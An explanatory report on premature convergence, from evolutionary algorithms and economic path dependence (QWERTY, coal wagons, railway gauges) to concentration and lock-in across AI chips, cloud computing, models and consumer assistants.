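# Diversity and premature convergence in AI platforms, rules, metrics and data

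## What is premature convergence?

Premature convergence means settling on one option before learning enough about the alternatives. The term comes from computer science, where it describes a common failure in programs that look for good solutions by trial and selection. Several writers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole. They worry that companies, governments and researchers are converging early on a few suppliers, sets of rules, tests of progress and stores of data, and that other options will be gone by the time anyone wants them. People disagree about whether this is happening, and about whether it would be bad, since some convergence is clearly useful.

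### The origin of the term

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, makes slightly altered copies of some and discards the worst. Keeping a population allows different candidates to explore different regions of the space of possible solutions. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, defines premature convergence as the collapse of the population into copies, or near copies, of one candidate before the search has properly explored that space. Mauldin (1984) had already treated it as a familiar problem in *Maintaining Diversity in Genetic Search*.

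A toy problem called TwoMax shows the mechanism. Each candidate is a row of n digits, all of them zeros or ones, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. With 30 digits, a row with fifteen of each scores 15, the lowest possible, while all ones and all zeros both score 30. So the landscape of scores has two hills, and climbing one means moving away from the other. (One version of the problem gives the all-ones row a bonus, which makes its hill the higher.)

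In each round, a simple evolutionary algorithm run on this problem picks a candidate at random, copies it, and flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/n. The copy replaces the worst member of the population if it scores at least as well. If some candidate reaches all zeros first, its exact copies match or beat everything else in the population, so they replace weaker candidates, including those still partway up the other hill. Once those are gone, the algorithm can only reach the other hill if every digit of a copy flips at once, which has a probability of 1 in nⁿ, or about 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁴ for 30 digits. Unless the population is large relative to the length of the row, it usually gets stuck on one hill in this way.

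Forbidding duplicates does not keep a population on both of TwoMax's hills. The population still fills up with rows that are all zeros except for a single 1, each different but all on the same hill. A method called deterministic crowding works better because a new candidate may replace only its own parent. Each line of descent therefore climbs separately and has an equal chance of ending on either hill. With ten lines, the chance that the population ends up holding both summits is at least 1 − 2⁻⁹, or about 99.8 per cent. It then contains only two distinct rows, fewer than when duplicates are forbidden. TwoMax is an artificial problem, so this result proves nothing about markets or laboratories, but it does show that the number of distinct options can be a misleading measure of diversity.

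In *Adaptive Selection Methods for Genetic Algorithms*, Baker (1985) looked for a way to detect premature convergence before it happened. He observed that a common cause is a "super individual", a candidate so much fitter than the rest that its offspring crowd out theirs within a generation or two. One measure of convergence is the number of genes on which at least 95 per cent of the population agree, but this number rises only after the search has discarded potentially vital genetic material. As an earlier signal, Baker proposed the percentage of the population that produces offspring.

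A population can converge without stalling. If it gathers low on one hill, it keeps improving until it reaches the top. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents proposed training methods to correct known faults in the behaviour of AI models. In most of the ten runs, the proposals collapsed onto a single mechanism part-way through, yet the phase after that still contributed about the last fifth of the final score. Rapid progress in AI is therefore only weak evidence against premature convergence.

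Mauldin defines premature convergence by its outcome, which is that the population has converged on a point that is not the best, while Sudholt defines it by the process, in which the population converges before exploring enough of the search space. A search that converges quickly on one hill, which turns out to be the highest, is premature only in Sudholt's sense. *Diversity Handling In Evolutionary Landscape* (2014) acknowledges that loss of diversity alone does not show which hill the population is on. The programmer knows where the highest hills are on a test problem, but nobody knows this for AI, so Sudholt's definition is the usable one there.

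### The idea applied to AI

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) extends the idea from programs to people, using the history of peptic ulcers as an example. For decades physicians had two hypotheses about the cause, excess stomach acid and bacterial infection. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept working on it, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published the evidence that got the hypothesis accepted. The example is persuasive partly because we now know the answer, but a doctor who backed the acid theory in 1960 was following the best-known evidence of the day.

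AI could speed up this kind of agreement among researchers. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a community in which every researcher who consults an AI tool receives the method of whoever is currently performing best. In effect, this deliberately creates Baker's super individual. The simulation measures diversity as the average number of decisions on which two researchers differ, added up over time, so a community that agrees late scores higher than one that agrees immediately.

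The AI systems in this report are mostly foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and people then adapt to many uses. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest current capability. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) so that anyone may download and run it. DeepSeek V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

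Convergence could happen in at least four domains, and the kind of evidence differs in each.

Platforms are services that other people build on. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the US industry could become a "digital monoculture", because established technology firms control computing infrastructure, training data, foundation models and the channels for reaching customers. CSET says the market's organisation is only beginning to solidify.

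Evidence on whether governance regimes are converging is mixed. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. The researchers expected fragmentation, based on the prevailing account, but found the bodies arriving at equivalent priorities. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes a patchwork with overlapping demands. Both can be right, since bodies that agree on aims may still impose different paperwork on the same company.

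Metrics are the measures by which people judge progress, such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a well-known benchmark with questions from 57 subjects. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that topping a leaderboard attracts investment and recruits, so developers build for whatever the leaderboard measures. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, adds that an apparently technical benchmark may reflect cultural and political preferences.

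Data sources are the text, images and records that models learn from. Many competing developers have trained models on text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

### Four properties that come apart

People arguing about diversity in AI tend to conflate four claims: that a few actors hold most of a market, that the options are alike, that nobody can leave, and that the situation will last. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

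Concentration means that a few actors hold a large share of a market or activity, while homogeneity means that the options on offer are alike, however many actors offer them. If five rival developers each have a fifth of the market but all train on the same text, a buyer may get the same mistake from every one of them. How alike real rivals are is an empirical question. A market can also be concentrated without being homogeneous, since one company could sell a dozen systems that have little in common.

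Lock-in occurs when a choice persists because leaving is too costly or because something prevents it. A market can be concentrated without lock-in if one supplier serves everyone but customers could move their files and software elsewhere in an afternoon. Economists would call that market contestable, meaning that a new or smaller supplier could easily displace the leader. A market can also have lock-in without a dominant supplier. For example, five suppliers might each serve a fifth of the hospital market and lock in their clients by storing records in a format that only their own software can read. Economic models of lock-in explain how switching costs build up, and models of option value estimate the value of keeping an alternative available until people know more.

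Persistence into the far future is a much stronger claim than lock-in. Most of medicine accepted the acid theory of ulcers for about thirty years, which was bad for patients but is a short time on a scale of centuries. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists path dependence (the influence of early, sometimes accidental, choices on later ones) and lock-in among the social forces that will shape AI. But he also lists divergence between regimes and the mobilisation of opponents, and he expects AI's course to branch, reverse or jump as these forces interact. His historical cases are, as he says, analogies, so they cannot show that every choice about AI will remain reversible. But they suggest that anyone who predicts permanence has to explain why the usual opposition would fail.

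A market could be concentrated, uniform and hard to leave without having converged prematurely, if everyone tried the alternatives thoroughly and then dropped them. The Bennett School, for instance, found that stated priorities were homogeneous, but did not establish whether anyone had tested different priorities first.

### Measuring concentration

Of the four properties, concentration has the most settled measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is

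50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so shares of 60, 20 and 20 would raise the index to 4,400, although there are still three firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For 3,800 that is about 2.6, so the market is somewhat more concentrated than one with three equal firms.

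The index depends on how the analyst defines the market. Suppose the shares of 50, 30 and 20 are shares of chatbot subscriptions, and all three firms rent their computers from a single cloud company that has no rivals. The subscription market scores 3,800 and the cloud market scores 10,000. Both numbers are correct, but a regulator who looked only at the first would miss the three firms' dependence on one supplier.

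The index doesn't measure the other properties either. The five developers above score 2,000 whether they train on the same text or on five unrelated collections, and so do the five hospital suppliers with their unreadable formats. The supplier whom customers could leave in an afternoon scores 10,000, the maximum. Because the index measures a market at a single moment, it gives the same value to a market with one permanent leader and to one in which the three firms trade places every year.

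### What convergence buys

Agreement is useful because a common standard lets one company's product work with another's, and a shared benchmark lets a buyer compare two models without testing both from scratch. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue for governing AI through voluntary standards that interested parties reach by consensus in an open process. They draw on the record of standards in earlier digital technologies, and call their approach "second-best" because practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach.

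Another gain is scale. A model's performance improves predictably with more parameters, data and computing power, which is a reason to concentrate effort on a few very large models. Shared methods can also be reused in other fields. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) points to model designs that researchers developed for language and then used to predict protein structures. Even *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a polemic against uniformity, grants that common tools and benchmarks create momentum, though they also narrow the search.

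Evolutionary computing has a precise version of this trade-off. *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, De Jong's 1975 doctoral thesis, distinguished two ways of scoring a search. On-line performance counts every attempt, and suits a system that has to do useful work while it learns. Off-line performance counts only the improvements, and suits a search that can run its tests away from the system in use. Mauldin found that preserving diversity improved the off-line (best) result and worsened the on-line (average) one. AI is in both situations at once. A hospital that buys a weaker model from a small supplier gets worse on-line performance today, while any off-line benefit may go to somebody else years later. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to converge, because one is counting on-line performance and the other off-line.

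In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly attention was spread across keywords in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, the year of the Transformer (the design behind today's large language models), and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. They consider the objection that concentration is simply what efficient research looks like, and reply that a field can pursue its winning approach while keeping the variety from which a successor must come. They argue that it should do so because nobody can identify the next breakthrough in advance. Keywords are a rough guide to ideas, since papers with the same vocabulary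 may differ considerably in method. The argument, even if correct, supports keeping some variety but doesn't establish how much.

Whether convergence is premature probably depends on what people are agreeing on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* draws on interviews to recommend that traditional international standards bodies keep to well-established "trailing-edge" issues and leave "leading-edge" technical ones to partner organisations, partly because the technology moves faster than the standards bodies do. A file format for incident reports would presumably be a trailing-edge issue, while a test for whether a frontier model is safe would, for now, be a leading-edge one.

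## When does settling early cost more than it saves?

Settling early saves the cost of running several options side by side, but gives up whatever the abandoned options would have been worth. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in keyboards, railways and forests. None of that work concerned AI, but it shows which facts we would need to judge the same trade-off in AI.

### How a market settles by accident

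The best-known model of path dependence comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers technologies that compete for adopters and improve as more people adopt them. An earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), works through the simplest case, in which two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Each picks whichever technology benefits them more at the time and then keeps it. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone benefits more from a technology that others have already adopted, because engineers learn from the machines in use.

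Suppose the second type of adopter prefers B by 3, and each past adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its payoff. To this type an unused A is worth 7, say, and an unused B is worth 10. If 11 people have adopted A and 5 have adopted B, A pays 7 + 5.5 = 12.5 and B pays 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, which is a tie. One more adopter of A breaks it. In general, the second type chooses A once

A's lead > preference for B ÷ gain per adopter = 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6.

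The first type was going to choose A anyway, so once A leads by more than 6 adopters, everyone chooses it. Its lead can then only grow, and the market has locked in.

If the first type prefers A by 3, B can win in the same way. Until one of them wins, A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings at coin-tossing. The standard results for coin-tossing give each technology an even chance, with lock-in after 49 arrivals on average. If the first type preferred A by only 1.5, B would need a lead of four to lock in, and its chance of winning would rise to 7 in 11. An observer who knows everyone's tastes can work out these odds but not the winner, which depends on who happens to arrive early.

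The result depends on payoffs that keep rising with use. Payoffs from hydroelectric power fall instead, because builders take the best dam sites first. When payoffs fall, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, and Arthur shows that the market ends up split about evenly. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from experience run out before either gets far enough ahead.

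In this model, a subsidy that works early can fail later. When A's lead reaches seven, the second type gets only 0.5 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 1 on B would win those adopters back. Twenty adopters later, the lead is 27 and the gap is 27 × 0.5 − 3 = 10.5, so the same subsidy would not change their choice. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process at the outset. He was less optimistic about using subsidies to keep two options in balance, because a small subsidy will not revive the loser and a large one may drive out the winner.

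So far nobody has necessarily lost anything, since half the adopters wanted A to win and half wanted B. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert describes a second version of the model in which there is a real loss. All adopters are alike, and A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each new adopter chooses A because its payoff is higher at the time. After ninety adoptions A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 if all ninety had chosen it.

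In 1995 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody would notice this. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to early adopters and raise the price later. If the payoffs rise in a straight line, the company would have to make up a shortfall of 6 for the first buyer and a little less for each one after, or 63 in all. From the twenty-first buyer on, B would need no subsidy. Puffert accepts the logic but replies that the company would have to know B's future payoffs, which people usually don't know when a technology is untested. The strategy also requires B to have an owner. AI companies own their models and can sell them at a loss for years, but nobody owns the habit of judging models by a particular benchmark.

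### What an untried alternative is worth

People who don't know how good B is can still work out what finding out would be worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Economists call this value quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept based on people's dislike of risk. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

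Let A be worth 10 for certain. B is worth 20 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, so its average value is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4. Anyone who has to commit today should choose A and get 10. But suppose it is possible to learn B's true value first. Then people will choose B when it is worth 20 and A when it isn't, which yields

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13.

Keeping B available is therefore worth up to 3, even though B is the worse bet today. This calculation uses plain averages, so it doesn't assume that anyone is cautious. The result also doesn't depend on how bad a bad B is, unless testing B does harm of its own. If the 2 were a zero, the answer would still be 13, because nobody would choose B once testing showed it was bad.

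The sum changes if people can adopt A now and leave it later. Let leaving cost s, where s is less than 10. They start with A, learn about B, and switch if B turns out to be worth 20, which yields

0.3 × (20 − s) + 0.7 × 10 = 13 − 0.3s.

Waiting yields 13, so the gain from waiting is now only 0.3s, where s is the switching cost. If s is 1, the gain is 0.3, and even a short delay in getting the benefits of A could easily lose more than that. If s is 10 or more, nobody would switch, and the full 3 is at stake again.

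This argument assumes that people learn about B while everyone is using A. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and note that Arrow and Fisher built it into the original analysis. It means that information arrives with time, whatever anyone decides. But people often learn what is wrong with a technology, and how to fix it, by using it. If everyone has stopped using B, nobody learns about it, so nobody discovers a reason to switch, even if switching is easy.

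So waiting for B and keeping B available are different policies with different values. The table excludes the cost of running a test and any losses from delay.

| Policy | Value if switching costs 1 | Value if switching costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts A and nobody tests B | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone adopts A while a few people test B | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Everyone waits for the test before choosing | 13 | 13 |

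When switching is easy, a small test captures nearly all of the benefit, and everybody else has little reason to hold back. The test is worth much less when switching is hard, because its results come too late to help much, so the case for delaying adoption is stronger.

### Exploration and exploitation

The organisation theorist James March gave this choice its usual names in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation means using and refining what already works, and exploration means trying things whose value is unknown. March argued that organisations drift towards exploitation because its rewards are surer and come sooner. He also argued that an organisation that only explores spends its resources on experiments and never gets good at anything.

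He illustrated the problem with a simulated organisation that has a set of official beliefs. Members gradually adopt these beliefs, while the organisation gradually adopts the beliefs of members who know more than it does. When members learned quickly, everyone agreed early and the organisation ended up knowing less than it did with slow learners, because the quick learners gave up their unusual beliefs, including the correct ones, before the organisation could adopt them. For the same reason, a modest flow of new recruits could help, even though the average recruit knew less than the person they replaced.

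The philosopher Kevin Zollman found something similar in simulations of scientific communities, published in 2007 and 2010. His simulated researchers chose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one whose rate was uncertain. Each researcher used the method that currently looked better, then updated their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. Communities in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed sooner, but they settled on the worse method more often than communities in which each researcher saw only a few neighbours' results.

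Bad luck can lead a community to abandon the better option. Suppose the old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and the new one cures 51 per cent. In a trial of 100 patients, there is a 38 per cent chance that the new treatment will cure fewer than 50. If the whole community sees this disappointing result, everyone may drop the new treatment, and no further trials will correct the mistake. In a sparse network, only a few people see the result, so others keep testing the treatment. Zollman applied the idea to the history of ulcer research, where a single influential study had a similar effect. He also found that stubborn researchers could offer the same protection as a sparse network, since they keep testing a method after others have given up. Combining the two was harmful, because the community then took far too long to agree.

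Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general the effect is by rerunning the model with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Limited communication improved accuracy in only a small part of that range, where the problem was hard because there were few researchers, small trials and methods with nearly equal success rates. Elsewhere, well-connected communities were about as accurate, and faster. Misleading trials are rarer when one method is clearly better. If the new treatment cured 60 per cent of patients, for example, the chance of fewer than 50 cures in a trial of 100 would fall below 2 per cent. And when two methods are nearly equal, picking the wrong one makes little difference to each patient. Zollman's result is therefore a good reason to keep some trials of the less popular method going, but it does little to justify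 stopping scientists from reading each other's papers.

In Zollman's model, researchers test a method only when they think it is better, and real researchers have further reasons to stay with the majority. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, points to reviewers trained in the old approach and funders who want preliminary results. A doctoral student who has spent years mastering one kind of mathematics also has a lot to lose by changing to another. Mabrok also argues that science as a whole is stuck with frameworks that small changes no longer improve much, while much better ones exist out of reach. The incentives are real, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the larger claim, since a better framework is unknown until somebody finds it.

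The underlying problem is that early adopters pay to explore a technology and later users benefit. Arthur considered two remedies. The first is to give early adopters a right to compensation from later ones, as a patent does. But latecomers can get around a narrow right, and a broad one, such as a right over steam engines in general, stops other people from exploring. The second is for government to pay for exploration. Officials then have to guess which unpopular technologies are promising, and exploring many of them is expensive.

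### Keyboards, wagons and railway gauges

The QWERTY keyboard is the favourite historical example of a market settling too early. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes arrived at a similar layout by rearranging the keys of his early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington took over the machine in 1873, but it sold badly, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals had already found ways to build typewriters that didn't jam, some with ten very common letters in the middle row.

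In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and was designed for Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Typists could not easily change their habits, but manufacturers could by then change their keyboards cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

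That sentence makes two claims, that early events decided the outcome and that the outcome was a bad one. David based the second claim on US Navy experiments with the Dvorak keyboard, a rival patented in 1932. The Navy had reported that retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards, and found QWERTY "about as good a design as any alternative".

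The Navy's evidence was thin. Its main study compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 who had extra training on QWERTY, according to a 1999 article in *The Economist*, reprinted by the Independent Institute. The General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956) used two groups of ten, according to its title page. It found QWERTY at least as efficient, according to *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a popular article from Interesting Thing of the Day. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found that Dvorak had an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent, and the ergonomist Donald Norman has estimated about 10 per cent. If retraining took four weeks, a typist who became 5 per cent faster would need 80 weeks, rather than ten days, to make up the lost time. That might still be worthwhile for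 a young professional typist.

David's first claim has held up better. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered the argument about typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so when it mattered. Other historians doubt that QWERTY was much of an accident. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) argues that QWERTY and its European relatives were efficient solutions to the problems of their time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) traces the layout to careful design and an intellectual property strategy. This work is more about how QWERTY began than why it lasted, since a layout that suited the machines of the 1870s could still have stayed in use after the reasons for it were gone.

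Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, history decided the outcome but nothing was lost. In the second, people regret the outcome but could not have foreseen it, or could not fix it at a reasonable cost. In the third, they could have done better with what they knew at the time, but Liebowitz and Margolis say that nobody has demonstrated such a case. David (1997) replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that this scheme is of little use to historians and misleading about policy. The second degree still matters a good deal for AI, because people who don't yet know which option is best can't be blamed for choosing wrongly, but they can decide how hard it will be to change course.

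British coal wagons are a better example of a costly outcome than QWERTY. British railways went on using very small wagons until after the Second World War, although the economist Thorstein Veblen had mocked them in 1915. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons, owned and run by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, the law protected their rights, and the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons had gone. These obstacles disappeared when the government nationalised both industries. More research would not have helped, because people already knew that bigger wagons were better.

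Puffert considers the diversity of railway gauges (the distance between the rails) a much greater source of inefficiency than the choice of a narrow standard. The most common gauge in the world comes from a coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Many engineers today think it slightly too narrow, but they don't think a change would be worth the expense. Early builders tried alternatives, partly to make room for more powerful locomotives. These experiments were reasonable, but Puffert notes that better locomotive design soon removed most of the advantage, and each one left behind hundreds of miles of track that didn't connect with its neighbour's. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, and converting Spain's would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars.

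### What the answer turns on

The cases differ in how uncertain people were, whether they could learn more, what it would cost to switch, and what it cost to maintain variety. For a small test of B that runs while everyone uses A, these fit into one formula:

value of the test = q × p × (g − s) − k.

Here p is the chance that B is the better option, g is how much better it would be, q is the chance that the test reveals this, s is the cost of switching and k is the cost of keeping B going. In the earlier example p is 0.3 and g is 10. If q is 0.5 and s is 1, the test is worth running as long as k is less than 0.5 × 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 1.35.

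Because these terms multiply, uncertainty alone is not a reason to keep an alternative. If no test could tell A from B, q is zero and so is the benefit, however little anyone knows. With the coal wagons, hardly any uncertainty was left. The problem was s, which an early decision about who should own the wagons had made very large. People who set up a new system can often keep s low even when they don't know which option will win, for instance by requiring file formats that any supplier's software can read.

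The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much variety to keep. Suppose several untried alternatives each have a 0.3 chance of being worth 20, and people will learn which are good before they choose. The first alternative adds 3 to the expected value, as before. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The third adds 1.47, the fourth 1.03 and the fifth 0.72. If each costs 1 to maintain, four are worth keeping. This assumes that the alternatives succeed or fail independently. A second alternative so similar to the first that both would fail for the same reason adds nothing but still costs 1.

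## Are AI platforms tipping toward one winner?

A market tips when one supplier's lead starts to reinforce itself, as technology A's does in Arthur's model once enough people have adopted it. This could happen in at least four layers of AI: chips, cloud computing, models, and distribution to users. Chips look closest to tipping, because Nvidia has led for years and has built its own software around its chips. Models look furthest from tipping, because a new one takes the top position every couple of months, although the top models come from the same few companies.

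### Chips

Most developers train and run large models on Nvidia's processors. The company has the largest share of the AI chip market, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Its exact share depends on how analysts count chips that companies design for their own use and don't sell. Google, for example, designs processors with Broadcom and runs its own models on them, so sales figures leave out some of Nvidia's competition.

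Software is the main force pushing the AI chip market toward one winner. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and nearly twenty years of shared code depends on it. Each new program makes the chips more useful, which attracts more buyers, who write more programs. In 2024 the French competition authority listed the industry's dependence on CUDA among the risks to competition in generative AI.

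Large buyers can escape this more easily than small ones. Suppose a company must spend $50 million to adapt its software to a rival chip that costs $2,000 less. Switching saves money only if the company buys more than 25,000 chips. A frontier developer buys far more than that, while a university laboratory might buy a hundred. So it makes sense that Advanced Micro Devices, Nvidia's closest rival in selling such chips, has signed billion-dollar deals with several AI laboratories and cloud companies.

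Bundling could extend Nvidia's lead into neighbouring markets. According to NDTV, US Justice Department officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. (Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, in 2025 and hired its engineers.) For example, a customer short of chips might earn 5,000 dollars from each extra one. If buying Nvidia's networking equipment brought it 1,000 extra chips, a rival's equally good equipment would have to be 5 million dollars cheaper to win the order. The department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, and its investigation may end without action.

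### Cloud computing

Most developers rent at least some of their computers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). If the three had equal shares, each would hold about 22 per cent, and together they would add 3 × 22.2² ≈ 1,480 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Unequal shares would raise that figure, and so would the companies in the remaining third. We can't tell from the two-thirds figure alone whether the market is highly concentrated, which US merger guidelines define as an index above 1,800.

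The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to profit from AI because developers need ever more computing power. Cloud companies get paid whether or not the developers succeed. This is a good explanation of why the three should stay large, but not of why one would drive out the other two.

A company that has stored its data with one provider and trained its engineers on that provider's tools needs a strong reason to leave. But large customers can split their business among several providers. Anthropic, for example, has bought computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which makes it harder for any of them to dictate terms.

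### Models

Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. If training costs $1 billion, a supplier with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger supplier's cost advantage is the traditional reason to expect a single winner.

The cost of training would be a stronger reason to expect a single winner if rivals had to spend as much as the leader. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates the computing used in training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 after training that took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in April 2026, scored 149.7 with about 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh as many. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5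 estimate speculative, but if it is even roughly right, a developer that releases a comparable model eight months after the leader can avoid most of the leader's training costs.

User data could also help a leader. Developers can learn from people's conversations where their models fail, and fixing those failures attracts more users. Open-weight models help test how much this matters, because anyone can run a private copy from which the developer learns nothing. Yet these models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

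A lead in AI-assisted research could be more dangerous, because it would act on the speed of progress itself. Suppose the leading developer is G months ahead. Its better research tools add a fraction a to that lead each month, while rivals claw back a fraction c by reading its papers, hiring its staff and studying its products. After t months its lead is

G × (1 + a − c)ᵗ.

Suppose the leading platform is 4 months ahead. If its faster research extends the lead by 10% a month and copying reduces it by 5%, the lead grows to 7.2 months within a year. If those rates are swapped, the lead shrinks to 2.2 months. So faster research by the leader produces tipping only if it extends the lead faster than copying reduces it.

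The gaps between published models don't suggest that AI platforms have tipped toward one winner yet. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models of 2026, which are mostly Chinese, lag by four months, at the low end of that range. But these comparisons mostly cover released models. A company could be pulling ahead with a model that it keeps for its own researchers, and the comparisons would not show this until later.

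In August 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). He said that new models were arriving almost weekly and that the cost of building a competitive one seemed to be falling. He declined to say whether four or five major laboratories were enough. He was concerned about the markets for the chips, power and construction that developers depend on, where an existing monopoly could squeeze its customers or a company could buy control.

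### Distribution to users

ChatGPT is the best-known AI product, and OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Google, Microsoft and Meta can add assistants to products people already use, such as phones, office software and messaging apps. User counts don't measure market share, because one person may use several assistants.

That habit makes tipping less likely than it was for social networks. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a chatbot works just as well if none of their friends use it. Defaults are a greater worry, because someone whose phone comes with an assistant may never try another, even a better one. In September 2025, a US court ruling in a case about Google's search monopoly barred the company from making exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app as well as its search engine.

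Switching assistants may also become harder as they take on more work. Today a user can paste the same question into two chatbots and compare the answers. An assistant that has learned someone's preferences and has access to their email, calendar and bank account will be much harder to replace. The assistant layer could therefore tip later, even if it shows few signs of tipping now.

### Does turnover show that the market is contestable?

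GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI published the finding in early July 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

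These figures count models, so a company that already holds the top score adds to the total each time it releases a model that beats it. The table lists each model that set a new high between August 2025 and June 2026, using the scores and release dates Epoch AI published with its finding.

| Leading model | Company | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
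| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |

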